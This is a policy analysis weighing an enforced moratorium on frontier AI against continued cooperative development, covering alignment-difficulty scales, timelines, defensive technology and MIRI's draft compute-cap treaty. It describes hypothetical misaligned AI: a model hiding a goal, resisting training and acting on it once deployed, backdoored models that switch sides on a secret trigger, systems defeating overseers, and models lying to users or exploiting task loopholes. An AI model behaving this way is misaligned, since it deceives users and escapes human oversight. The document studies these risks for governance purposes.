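# A moratorium or continued cooperative development when alignment is hard and advanced AI is far off

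## The question: hard alignment, long timelines and two policies

Governments and companies that fear losing control of advanced AI can keep developing it together under shared rules, or they can agree to stop. The choice is hardest if making such AI safe is very difficult but nobody will be able to build it for decades. The difficulty is a reason to stop, but researchers may solve the problem in the meantime, and a halt today would give up many years of useful technology to avert a distant danger.

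Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. This report concerns transformative AI, which can fully replace a human remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task. Superintelligence is more advanced AI that is substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. A timeline here is the time until transformative AI exists. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024) classifies timelines as short if they are under 5 years, medium if they are 5 to 20 years, and long if they are over 20.

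Under cooperative development, several developers, who may work separately, continue to advance AI under shared rules and build and deploy protective uses of it first. These uses include better defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, forecasting tools for governments, and AI that does alignment research. The rules might require developers to test their systems for alignment and give outside assessors access. Supporters of this policy mostly expect dangerous AI to spread eventually, and they want careful developers to be well ahead of careless ones when it does.

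A moratorium is an internationally enforced halt to AI development above a set level of capability or compute, which the parties lift when stated conditions are met. Compute means the chips and computing work used to train and run AI. Engineers measure a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The halt applies to frontier models, those at or near the highest capability yet reached, and to their successors. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted one such treaty at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would stop dangerous advances until development can proceed without catastrophic risk, and leave today's safe applications in use. A moratorium goes further than a slowdown, which a single country could bring about with strict safety rules, but stops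 short of a permanent ban. It depends on verification, the means by which parties check that the others are keeping the agreement.

### What counts as hard

"Hard" has a fairly definite meaning here, based on Martin's earlier essay, *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023), which ranks possible worlds by which technique would be enough to align transformative AI. At levels 1 to 3, current training methods are enough. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. At levels 4 to 7, a system may learn to earn good ratings without sharing its raters' goals, and developers need experimental methods. Some of these use AI to help people supervise work they cannot check alone. Others use interpretability tools, which let researchers look inside a model for signs of deception. By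 level 7, systems routinely defeat this oversight too, but developers can still contain a misaligned system and learn from experiments on it.

From level 8 upwards, dangerous behaviour appears too quickly for anyone to react, or only after deployment, so researchers would need a theory of how AI systems generalise before they build a dangerous one. At level 9, no theory would make it possible to align systems built with deep learning, the method behind today's leading models, and developers would have to find a different kind of AI. At level 10, alignment is impossible. "Hard alignment" refers to levels 8 to 10, so it includes two levels at which alignment is possible and one at which it is not. Martin suspects a big jump in difficulty between levels 7 and 8.

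A follow-up article, *How difficult is AI Alignment?* (2024), explains why trial and error fails at this end of the scale. It describes a hypothetical company that spends years removing deception from its systems, succeeds with everything up to human-level intelligence, and then applies the same methods to a more advanced model. The new model adopts a hidden goal anyway, finds more sophisticated ways to resist the training, and acts on the goal once it is working outside the test environment. The methods' success on earlier systems was no evidence that they would work on the stronger one. If the world is like this, decades of steady progress on weaker models could leave the decisive problem unsolved.

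The scale only requires developers to align AI strong enough to reduce the danger from everyone else's unaligned AI, for instance by making computer networks very hard to attack, not AI of unlimited power. Cooperative development needs its protective systems to do the same thing, so whether that policy can achieve its aims depends largely on how hard alignment is.

### The 2024 comparison

Martin and colleagues compare strategies under different combinations of alignment difficulty and timeline to see which is preferable in each. Besides the two policies above, they consider "strategic advantage", in which the United States or a small group of allies takes control of its AI companies and races to build aligned transformative AI first. This strategy does best when alignment is easy or moderately difficult and timelines are short. It is not viable when alignment is hard, because winning the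 race does not help if nobody can control the resulting AI.

The comparison assumes that every strategy is feasible in principle. China and other leading AI countries might negotiate in good faith, states could coordinate to slow development if the evidence of danger were strong enough, and regulators could write rules that make companies test for alignment. Bad actors would not always overtake the projects that are trying to build aligned AI. The authors rank cooperative development as the easiest strategy to enact and a moratorium as the hardest, but they leave this ranking out of the table. They ask readers to start roughly indifferent between the strategies, which they admit is unrealistic, so that the table shows only the effect of the two variables. Someone who starts with a strong objection to worldwide enforcement should still become more favourable to a moratorium as alignment gets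 harder, but may never come to prefer it.

In comparing outcomes, the authors give first priority to preventing extinction and futures in which suffering outweighs flourishing. Their second priority is avoiding a permanent authoritarian order, and their third is avoiding the lock-in of any values, even decent ones. They don't rank economic and medical gains as a separate priority.

The table's axes are alignment difficulty, on a scale from 1 to 10, and the timeline, from about three years to more than thirty. The entries are the authors' judgements, not calculated from probabilities and payoffs. Each entry also assumes that the reader knows both the timeline and the difficulty, and critics have objected that nobody does.

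The case for cooperative development strengthens as timelines lengthen, however hard alignment is. The authors rule it out in their table for very short timelines, because developers would have too much to gain by racing or breaking the rules. The case for a moratorium strengthens as alignment gets harder. It is also stronger when alignment is easy but transformative AI is extremely close (the authors, writing in late 2024, had 2027 in mind), because a world with no time to adapt would still face misuse and conflict. The authors expect longer timelines to go with a slower takeoff, meaning a more gradual passage from AI that automates little of the economy to AI that automates all of it. They expect harder alignment to go with attack being easier than defence, because reliable defensive AI would be harder to build.

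When alignment is hard, the paper's table lists a moratorium as the only viable strategy on short and medium timelines. The paper calls further progress under those conditions a "suicide race". Whoever finishes first will have built a system that seeks power for its own ends, no matter how careful they were or which government backed them. On long timelines, the table lists cooperative development instead.

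The point at which the recommendation changes from a moratorium to cooperative development is less clear than the analysis's timeline bands suggest. The summary recommends a moratorium for hard alignment on short or medium timelines, which would mean up to 20 years, but the fuller discussion says a moratorium is generally preferable on timelines under ten years. The analysis therefore gives no firm answer to someone who expects transformative AI in fifteen years and thinks alignment will be very hard.

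The paper gives three reasons for the changeover. Several decades leave time for a breakthrough in alignment, perhaps through a new and safer kind of AI. Continuing development also keeps the benefits that AI brings before it becomes dangerous. And preparing a halt decades early may use up political capital long before the halt would matter.

### "Always" or "might"

Martin and colleagues state their claim about long timelines more strongly in one place than in others. When they explain the table, they write that on long enough timelines cooperative development is "always favored regardless of alignment difficulty". Elsewhere in the same analysis they write only that it "might still be favoured", and one of those passages is about alignment that "requires fundamentally new approaches", which describes levels 8 and 9 but not level 10.

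If transformative AI is thirty years away and alignment is at level 8, researchers might find the missing theory in year twenty, in which case continuing would have been the right choice. At level 10 there is no theory to find, and in year thirty the developers are at the start of the same suicide race they would have faced on a three-year timeline. The hope of a breakthrough is then no longer a reason to continue. The other two considerations, near-term benefits and the downside of acting too early, still have some force, but they only support stopping later instead of now. So if alignment is impossible, "always" can be true only as advice about the present decade. Continuing to the end leads to the outcome that the authors rank as the worst.

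The weaker wording avoids this problem, but the stronger one needs a way out, which the analysis offers. According to the analysis, cooperative development can turn into a moratorium fairly easily, through progressively stricter controls on frontier models. It also discusses agreements that would start a halt automatically once AI crossed a danger threshold. Such a conditional halt, an agreement to continue for now and stop at a stated date, capability or warning sign, is a third position between carrying on and halting early. It would have to work without anyone knowing for certain that alignment is impossible, because Levels 9 and 10 may look the same for a very long time. In both, every attempt to align a deep-learning system fails.

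Level 10 also has two definitions. In the original scale it means that nobody can align a superintelligent system, while in the 2024 analysis it means that nobody can align transformative AI. Under the first definition, developers could perhaps still build AI that replaces remote workers and strengthens defences, then stop short of superintelligence, so cooperative development has a safe endpoint. Under the second it has no safe endpoint, and the only open question is when to stop.

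How much to rely on a breakthrough is a separate question. In 2023, Martin called the prospects of a new paradigm safer than deep learning "pretty thin" and warned that years to decades of intense research might not be enough in the hard cases. The 2024 follow-up is a little more open to the possibility, describing substantially different kinds of AI as plausible, especially if human-level AI is not very near. But it says only that their alignment problems would be different, and they could be worse.

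### Two ways for a timeline to be long

Most forecasts from 2026 give timelines far shorter than 20 years. For example, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". That condition is important because a timeline can be long for two different reasons.

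The technology may simply develop slowly. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies catastrophic risks, discusses this possibility in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). Ord's example of someone with long timelines is Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045. That is 19 years from the end of 2026, so even this standard example of a long timeline now falls just inside the medium band. Longer waits remain possible. Ord's own median for transformative AI, which is defined somewhat differently, is 2038, but Ord gives an 80% chance to a range of 3 to 100 years.

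Governments may also make the timeline long. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, the United States and China act decisively to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the reasoning that people cannot prevent superintelligence for good but can slow it down until the world is ready. *A Narrow Path*, a report that Martin and colleagues cite as a detailed case for a moratorium, goes further and proposes a 20-year halt.

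A halt of that length would by itself extend the timeline to the edge of the table's long-timeline region. When alignment is hard and the timeline is long, the table's recommendation is cooperative development. But if states therefore lifted the halt, the timeline would return to its earlier length, and the recommendation would again be a moratorium. This circularity disappears if the timeline axis is read as the time transformative AI would take without a moratorium. The success of a halt is then never a reason to lift it, and a forecast of 2045 supports cooperative development only to the extent that it reflects technical obstacles.

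The two kinds of long timeline also differ in what keeps them long. When the technology itself is slow to develop, nobody has to enforce the delay, and a country that tries to rush ahead meets the same obstacles as everyone else. In that case, long timelines plausibly go with gradual takeoff. When policy causes the delay, it lasts only as long as the parties keep the agreement and can verify that the others do. Chips may keep improving during the halt and create an overhang, which is unused potential that can make progress sudden when the halt ends. A government that left the agreement might then be a year or two from transformative AI, even if the agreement had put it decades away.

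## The case for continued cooperative development

The best-known supporters of cooperative development think that advanced AI could be dangerous, but that an early halt would achieve little or would not last. They think people should spend the years before dangerous AI arrives building defences against it. Martin and colleagues model the policy on proposals by Vitalik Buterin, Holden Karnofsky and Carl Shulman, who disagree about how much central direction it needs.

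Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that the direction of technological progress matters as well as its speed. Some inventions reduce the harm that others do, and the pursuit of profit will not produce enough of them. Buterin therefore proposes d/acc, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which means speeding up some technologies more than others, favouring those that make defence easier than attack without giving a central authority more power. In a follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), Buterin justifies combining these two aims by arguing that free societies do well when defence is easy, while easy attack leads to conflict and eventually to rule by the strongest. Buterin rejects a general slowdown because delay does harm and whoever cheats most would get ahead. Buterin concedes that restraint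 has worked so far with nuclear weapons but argues that it can't work forever.

Karnofsky, who helped devise the safety policies that AI companies began adopting in 2023, relies more on luck and on the number of aligned systems. In *Success without dignity* (2023), he argues that people could avoid an AI takeover even if they handle the problem badly. The first systems of roughly human ability might be easy to align. Aligned systems would then greatly outnumber misaligned ones and could help people contain the rest. He put the chance of avoiding takeover in such a badly run world at more than 10%, but didn't intend the estimate to be reassuring.

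Shulman, a researcher on advanced AI, told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that trustworthy AI advisers could help voters and governments make better decisions and help rival states reach agreements. He also argued that a late pause would be far more valuable than an early one.

### How the positions have moved

Buterin's 2023 essay had no specific plan for slowing dangerous AI. Critics replied that its approach, d/acc, would be fine given fifty years but not given three. Buterin called this the most compelling objection to the essay and answered it in 2025 with two measures. One is legal liability, which might extend to the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks and uses to cause a catastrophe. The other, in case liability is too weak, is the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Buterin still held this view in March 2026, when Senator Bernie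 Sanders wanted to stop the building of AI data centres. Basu (2026) reported in *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call* that Buterin would rather have the ability to cut compute than a complete halt.

Karnofsky has been closer to the moratorium camp than this grouping suggests. In *We're not ready*, from October 2023, he wrote that if it were up to him the world would pause at once, chip production included, and might then alternate small advances with further pauses for decades. He feared that campaigners would get only a partial pause, and so he promoted company policies that would make pauses conditional on danger. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, from February 2026, he defended Anthropic's decision to drop its implied commitment to pause alone, a change that he had led as an employee. He now thinks such commitments were never a good idea, but he would still not want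 Anthropic to press on with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause were available. (Karnofsky has disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in the company.)

Martin and colleagues also count Anthropic among the policy's supporters. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading companies to deliberately slow the improvement of their models. According to Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed the call and the White House resisted it. Amodei still opposes a halt. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes him as saying that pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable", and replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over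 China. Axios describes the *AI 2040* plan as a verified slowdown in which companies in several countries continue to scale up, slowly and safely. By the end of 2026, supporters of continued development were arguing about its pace as well as its direction.

### How the policy would work

Careful developers first need a lead over careless ones. The shared rules help by holding careless developers back, and governments may also work closely with a few trusted companies.

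The lead disappears at once if someone steals the model. In February 2026 Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) from state-backed thieves within about two years, except by pausing development or restricting the model's use so tightly that the effect would be similar. A developer with twenty years has a much better chance of solving this problem.

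Supporters also disagree about who should have the lead. In what Buterin calls Plan C, safety-minded laboratories would get ahead of less trusted ones and then push for a worldwide halt. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports his objection that this would breed mistrust even among the safety-minded laboratories. Buterin would rather spread defensive capacity widely and give more people access to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports that he also supports international oversight and cryptographic checks. Because a published model gives nobody much of a lead, Buterin's version of the policy depends far more on defence than on a head start.

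The leading developers next align a system of about human ability and put copies of it to work on protection. Many copies could do alignment research, such as running large numbers of analyses of how a more advanced model reaches its conclusions. Karnofsky points out that this research does not have to keep pace with AI progress for long. It would be enough to find a cheap alignment method that works on stronger systems, or to demonstrate danger convincingly enough to bring in strict controls. Other copies would find and fix security holes in software, perhaps until computer networks could contain even very capable AI. Aligned systems would also take over work throughout the economy, leaving a misaligned system fewer ways to gain money and influence.

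Decision support is hard to set up between rivals. Shulman's best case is a model that both the United States and China trust, but a country that is behind in AI can't easily inspect its rival's system. Developers can train a model to behave normally until it receives a secret signal and then switch sides. Even full access to the source code would not rule this out, since people have hidden vulnerabilities in open-source software before. As a partial remedy, Shulman suggests that the weaker side could have its own AI cross-examine the stronger one, under rules that make a lie hard to sustain. This relies on the fact that checking an argument is often easier than finding it.

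Meanwhile, governments tighten the rules as evidence comes in. A government might begin by requiring developers to report on their largest training runs, then legally require the safety practices that the better companies already follow, and finally ban some kinds of AI system. Karnofsky has found policymakers much more willing to require practices that companies already follow than ones no company has adopted yet.

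This last part of the mechanism has already proved difficult. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that its model posed little risk of helping people make weapons. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this position a "grey zone" and expects developers to be in it for a long time. If governments act only on proof of danger, they may not tighten the rules during that time. The companies' incentives make this worse. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic said the costly measures attached to its thresholds had discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed one.

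### How much lead time a defence needs

Buterin's 2025 essay opens with a story in which a dangerous airborne virus appears in 2042. A day after scientists identify its sequence, people can update their pocket air testers to detect it. Instructions for making a vaccine with ordinary medical equipment are due within weeks. About 60% of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected. Two months later the outbreak is over, partly because filters were already cleaning the air in most buildings.

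The quick parts of this response depend on the slow work of fitting filters. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that each infected person would normally infect three others, that filters in every building would halve this, and that people's precautions would cut what remains by 60%. Each case then causes 3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 new ones, and the outbreak dies out. Without filters, each case causes 1.2 new ones, and the outbreak grows. If builders fit filters in 5% of buildings a year, and the benefit rises in proportion, it takes nearly seven years to cover the third of buildings needed to bring new infections below one per case. If each person would normally infect four others, it takes fifteen years. If each would infect six, every case still causes 1.2 new ones even with filters in every building, so the filters only slow the outbreak until a vaccine is ready.

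On these assumptions, filters and precautions could not stop any of the three viruses on a timeline of under five years, but could stop two of them on a timeline of over twenty. Martin and colleagues give a more general reason for the delay. A whole society has to adopt a defence, by legal and voluntary means, whereas a single attacker can strike as soon as the weapon works.

### What a long timeline adds

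Defences, at least physical ones, do need time to mature, but somebody also has to use that time. Buterin remarks that a year in "wartime mode" can be worth a hundred years of complacent work. If he is even roughly right, twenty quiet years could produce less protection than a short emergency, although an emergency speeds up research more than it speeds up the refitting of buildings. Funding is also difficult because protective technologies often benefit everyone without earning much for their makers, and Buterin devotes a large part of the 2025 essay to new ways of funding them. Karnofsky wrote in 2023 that even decades of serious effort might not be enough for information security and alignment.

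Martin and colleagues also expect longer timelines to bring a slower takeoff. Progress from today's AI to transformative AI must be more gradual on average if it takes thirty years rather than three, but the last stretch could still be fast. Shulman expects progress to accelerate enormously once AI can automate AI research, and Karnofsky accepts that mere months could separate roughly human-level AI from something far more capable. Both could happen as easily after twenty-five years of slow progress as after two years of fast progress. If the long wait ends with the discovery of a new method, the takeoff could be even more abrupt, because developers would apply the method to chips accumulated over decades. It is therefore reasonable to expect gradual change during the years in which institutions adapt to weaker AI, but much less safe to expect it during the months in which developers could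 lose control.

Shulman gives the fullest version of the argument that a halt can come too soon. The extra time from a pause is most valuable when AI is powerful and improving quickly, because having two years instead of two months to align a system could then decide the outcome. Clear evidence of spectacular capabilities would also make governments more willing to act. An early pause could use up some of this willingness, and a voluntary one would let the companies least worried about the danger gain ground. Shulman would rather ask policymakers for measures that improve safety more and provoke less opposition, such as intensive alignment work and government powers to limit corner-cutting.

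These remarks were about a proposed six-month pause on training large models, and Shulman said he might think differently about a binding agreement backed by all the great powers. An internationally enforced moratorium would be such an agreement, so the worry about careful companies falling behind mostly doesn't apply to it, but the worry about political support still does.

Campaigning for a halt could use up political support or build it, and Karnofsky gives an example of each. In 2023 he thought an American law against larger training runs would probably do good even with weak enforcement, because it would show other countries how seriously the United States took the threat. He thought an executive order that the next president would probably cancel would do harm, and he feared people would decide that advocates of a pause had "cried wolf". That concern is more serious when a pause must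 last decades. If governments stop development in 2027 because of a danger expected in 2050, they will have to defend the decision for twenty years to voters who have seen no disaster and may attribute that to luck.

Martin and colleagues go further and suggest that even preparations for a moratorium could be counterproductive if they begin immediately. This is harder to accept, because negotiators need years to agree on inspections and engineers need years to design the equipment, and neither job requires anyone to stop developing AI. Buterin thinks that merely having the ability to cut compute would do developers little harm. The danger of acting too soon is therefore a good reason not to start a halt decades early, but it is only a weak argument against preparing for one.

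### Whether the option to halt stays open

Martin and colleagues think that cooperative development can shift to a moratorium fairly easily, while an overhang would make it riskier to resume development after a halt. If they are right, continuing is the prudent choice for anyone who is unsure, because it keeps both options open.

Chips are the main difficulty with this argument. Buterin estimates that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today. If a government waits twenty years and then stops the largest training runs, it may have only about five more years before dangerous training is possible on ordinary machines, unless it also stops chips and algorithms from improving. An early halt that let chips improve would have the same problem, but a late one would also begin with far more hardware in private hands, much of it perhaps in places unknown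 to inspectors.

Buterin proposes building the off switch into the hardware. Every industrial AI chip would contain a secure component that lets it run only if it receives a weekly signature from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them not affiliated with any military. The signatures would be the same for every chip, so nobody could keep one machine running and switch the others off. The scheme seems workable on paper, but it covers only the chips that have the component. The longer manufacturers sell chips without it, the more chips anyone enforcing a later halt would have to track down. Open-weight models raise a similar problem, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Buterin also wants wider access to such models, which could make the switch less useful.

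Commercial interests also grow. A commenter on *We're not ready* argued that a halt that covered hardware and lasted more than ten years would effectively dismantle the chip designer Nvidia, and that the public would not accept the job losses. Another replied that the leading chip companies might keep their position if the rules required new monitoring technology that they were well placed to supply. After twenty more years of growth, pension funds, armies and public services could depend on further progress in AI. A moratorium would leave existing applications running, which should soften the opposition, but it would not satisfy investors who had paid for growth.

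Fear may also grow. In September 2026 the heads of competing companies endorsed a slower pace, which few people would have predicted from their commercial interests, and the White House resisted. A frightening enough incident could overcome heavy lobbying. On a long timeline, however, nobody can be sure that such an incident will come before the danger does, and at the highest levels of alignment difficulty it may not.

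Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, lists three things that safe development requires in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026): progress on safety, the ability to judge risk, and "capability restraint", the ability to hold AI back. Treating restraint as a separate requirement is a better way to think about the flexibility argument, because continued development keeps the option of a halt open only if governments also set up chip registers, inspections and hardware locks. They have to start while chip production is still concentrated enough to control. Cooperative development that includes these measures is quite flexible, but without them it becomes less flexible every year.

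Martin and colleagues predict a dangerous surge in AI development after a halt, but the result may instead be a long stagnation. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI progress depends on a wave of investment, and that a pause would end that wave and be very hard to reverse. The two accounts agree only that resuming development would be difficult. If states can't restart development, people lose the benefits of advanced AI, perhaps for a very long time, but that is less serious than losing control of their future, which would happen if alignment is hard and states can't stop development.

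### When attack is cheap or the attacker is the AI

Critics' main objection is that some attacks may be so easy that no practical amount of defence can stop them. In the version Karnofsky discusses, Steven Byrnes suggests that there may be fairly straightforward ways to cause mass destruction that only draconian measures could prevent. In that case, even a thousand well-behaved AI systems for every bad one would not help much.

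Karnofsky replies that there is little sign of such weapons in history. Capable people have occasionally wanted to cause widespread destruction, but they have managed it only by gathering followers or taking over governments. He adds that a fairly small number of surviving humans could still defeat the attackers with help from aligned AI, and that a misaligned system is less likely to attack if it expects to lose.

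The historical point is weaker than it looks, because past attackers needed scarce skills and materials, and advanced AI would supply the skills. Karnofsky names biological advances that could help people make weapons as the one other exception to his general optimism about technology. Martin and colleagues expect transformative AI to invent at least some technologies that favour attack. The reply works best for cyberattacks, where a defender can fix a flaw once and send the fix to every machine, and worst for a pathogen that spreads faster than the filters can handle.

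Some protections against a misaligned AI don't require anyone to align it. Buterin recommends investing in secure software because an AI trying to take over might hack computers, in clean air because it might release a plague, and in better ways of checking information because it might persuade people to trust it or to distrust each other. But these protections cover only the routes that people have thought of, and they are designed for an attacker outside them. A misaligned system that repairs the software or advises the government would already have the access an attacker would want.

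Karnofsky considers three main reasons why his hopeful picture might fail: AI could outgrow its supervisors too quickly, human-level ability could bring misaligned ambitions, or attack could beat defence. He puts each at less than 50%, but the combined risk could still be large. If each had a 40% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all three were false would be only about 22%. The three are probably related, which would make that chance higher. In a later interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Wiblin summarises Karnofsky's view as roughly even odds of a good outcome even if people remain reckless. Those odds cover all possible levels of difficulty, so they do not apply to a world in which alignment is known to be hard.

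### What remains at difficulty 8 to 10

Karnofsky accepts that aligning even human-level AI might prove "fiendishly hard". If it does, most of the mechanism would fail. Developers would have no trustworthy strong systems to do alignment research, advise governments or fill the economy, and no aligned systems to outnumber misaligned ones. A lead would be worth little in what Martin and colleagues call a "suicide race". Shulman's idea of cross-examining an untrusted model could still help with weaker systems, but it might not work on a model able to defeat its overseers.

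Defences that do not depend on strong AI would remain useful even if alignment is hard. People can filter air, monitor wastewater for new diseases, and write critical software with mathematical proofs that it does what it should. These measures would limit what a misaligned system could do and might give people more time to respond after a mistake. Tested safety rules and working inspections would also be valuable however hard alignment is. But a government could have nearly all of these benefits during a moratorium, which would stop only frontier work. When alignment is this hard, the availability of good defences is therefore not a reason to build stronger models.

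Supporters can also defend continued frontier development by arguing that researchers will learn how to align AI by studying stronger models, that development brings near-term benefits, and that halting too soon is dangerous. These are reasons to stop later, not to build transformative AI while alignment remains unsolved, and some supporters acknowledge this. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Rodriguez and Cox explain that under Plan A, the slow joint programme in *AI 2040*, the parties could extend a pause indefinitely if alignment stayed unsolved. If alignment is hard, then, cooperative development is a policy for the years before a halt, and it can succeed only if its supporters have kept a halt possible.

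## The case for an early moratorium

Supporters of an early moratorium want governments to halt AI development soon, not just to keep the option open. They do not expect anything like present methods to align AI far more capable than people, and they think a failed attempt could be fatal. Several groups hold this view but disagree about what should stop.

The best-known public demand for a moratorium is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025. Its signatories want a ban on building superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep the result under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatures soon after the launch, including five Nobel laureates. The count later passed 71,000, including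 5,000 from the same petition run by the campaign group Ekō. The Future of Life Institute lists Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, from opposite ends of American politics, as signatories. The organisers cite worries about jobs, freedom and national security as well as extinction, so signatories don't necessarily think alignment is hard. If superintelligence is decades away, a ban on it would restrict very little today unless someone decides which earlier steps count as developing it.

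*A Narrow Path*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a longer programme. Countries would immediately adopt laws and set up institutions meant to stop anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. International institutions would then prevent rogue projects or rivalry between states from making these measures collapse. With these protections in place, scientists would learn how to measure intelligence and engineer safe systems, so that people could eventually build transformative AI under human control. The plan would rule out AI that improves other AI, AI that can break out of its environment and "unbounded" AI, and it would cap general intelligence. *Critique of The Narrow Path* (2024) objects that these conditions are costly and that the measures needed to meet them would be unpopular.

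The campaign movement PauseAI (2024) proposed a treaty against training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, unless developers can guarantee their safety. Any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP would count as more powerful. If alignment is unsolvable, nobody should ever train such systems under the proposal. PauseAI (2025) dropped the comparison with GPT-4 and asked for a temporary pause on "the most powerful general AI systems". *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which ControlAI's Andrea Miotti co-wrote, would have states ban human-level AI as well as superintelligence.

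### Why it would not matter who wins

These proposals rest on what Martin and colleagues call the "suicide race". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave its conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI far more capable than people could take control from them permanently.
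2. When somebody is first able to build such AI, nobody will know how to align it.
3. If it is misaligned, it will be as dangerous to its developers and their government as to everyone else.
4. Unless governments prevent it, somebody will build it.
5. Governments should therefore stop everyone from building it until somebody knows how to align it.

In this scenario, the winner of a race to advanced AI suffers the same fate as the loser, however careful the winner was. Neither side therefore has the reason to hurry that it would have in an ordinary arms race, where the winner gains at the loser's expense.

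The argument is weaker if it is uncertain whether alignment is hard. Suppose every developer has the same chance of failure. If that chance is 95%, being first is worth something in only one case in twenty, but if it is 10%, a government that expects its rival to build the system anyway still benefits from being first in nine cases out of ten. Scher and colleagues, who wrote MIRI's draft treaty, therefore offer unsure governments a further argument, that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable because regulators already impose strict precautions on dangers hundreds of times less likely. That is a good reason for rivals to stop together, but it does less to remove the temptation to cheat.

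None of the premises includes a date. A long wait could make the first one false if people built defences strong enough to contain any AI. Scher and colleagues doubt this, because superintelligence might invent kinds of weapon or manipulation that nobody has prepared for. Without such defences, a long wait helps only if people use it to solve alignment.

Scher and colleagues argue that alignment is not on course, citing easier problems that developers had not solved by 2025. Users could still trick leading models into producing forbidden output, and the models exploited loopholes in their tasks and lied to users despite developers' efforts to prevent this. These failures are a good reason to distrust current methods, but they are much weaker evidence about what researchers could achieve by 2050.

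The conclusion also applies only to building a dangerous system, so it doesn't rule out developing weaker ones. If the danger is thirty years away, governments could still prevent it by halting development in year twenty-five. The case for an *early* moratorium therefore also depends on whether a later halt would come too late or no longer be possible.

### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues have drafted a complete treaty of fifteen articles. They want it to cover every country, because a partial halt would gain little time. By their estimate, if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but let others continue, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

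The United States and China would lead the coalition and at first be the only members of its Executive Council. The council would act by consensus, which would give each country a veto. A technical body would set detailed rules and coordinate inspections. In an emergency, its director-general could change the training limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

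The parties would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to submit its code and data in advance, use only approved techniques and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. The upper limit is deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was still near the frontier in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. People could keep using those models, but further training of any one of them would be capped at 10²³ FLOP.

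To enforce these limits, governments have to know where the chips are. Nobody would be allowed to keep a cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s outside a monitored site. (The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) At half their top speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A data centre with 100,000 of them could reach 10²⁴ in under three hours. The limit therefore leaves hobbyists alone but makes a forbidden run on unmonitored chips very slow.

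Governments would look for existing chips through sales records, satellite images, electricity use, interviews and whistleblowers. Large data centres are hard to hide because each H100 draws about as much power as an average American home. Small clusters are much harder to find, and smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The treaty gives each country 120 days to find and consolidate all its clusters, but its authors' timetable allows until the second year for clusters of about 16 chips.

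New chips are easier to track. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. Inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory to a monitored site. There they would use cameras and power measurements, and they would limit the speed of connections between chips, since training needs much faster connections than running a finished model. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

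The parties would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, because better algorithms would otherwise make a fixed compute limit less effective. They would restrict work on better AI chips and on ways to train models across scattered sites. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them and keep track of where they work. Whistleblowers and their families could claim asylum.

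The treaty would stop progress in general ability but let existing AI services continue. It encourages research for particular uses such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling. The technical body could exempt safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology from the training rules, even above the upper limit.

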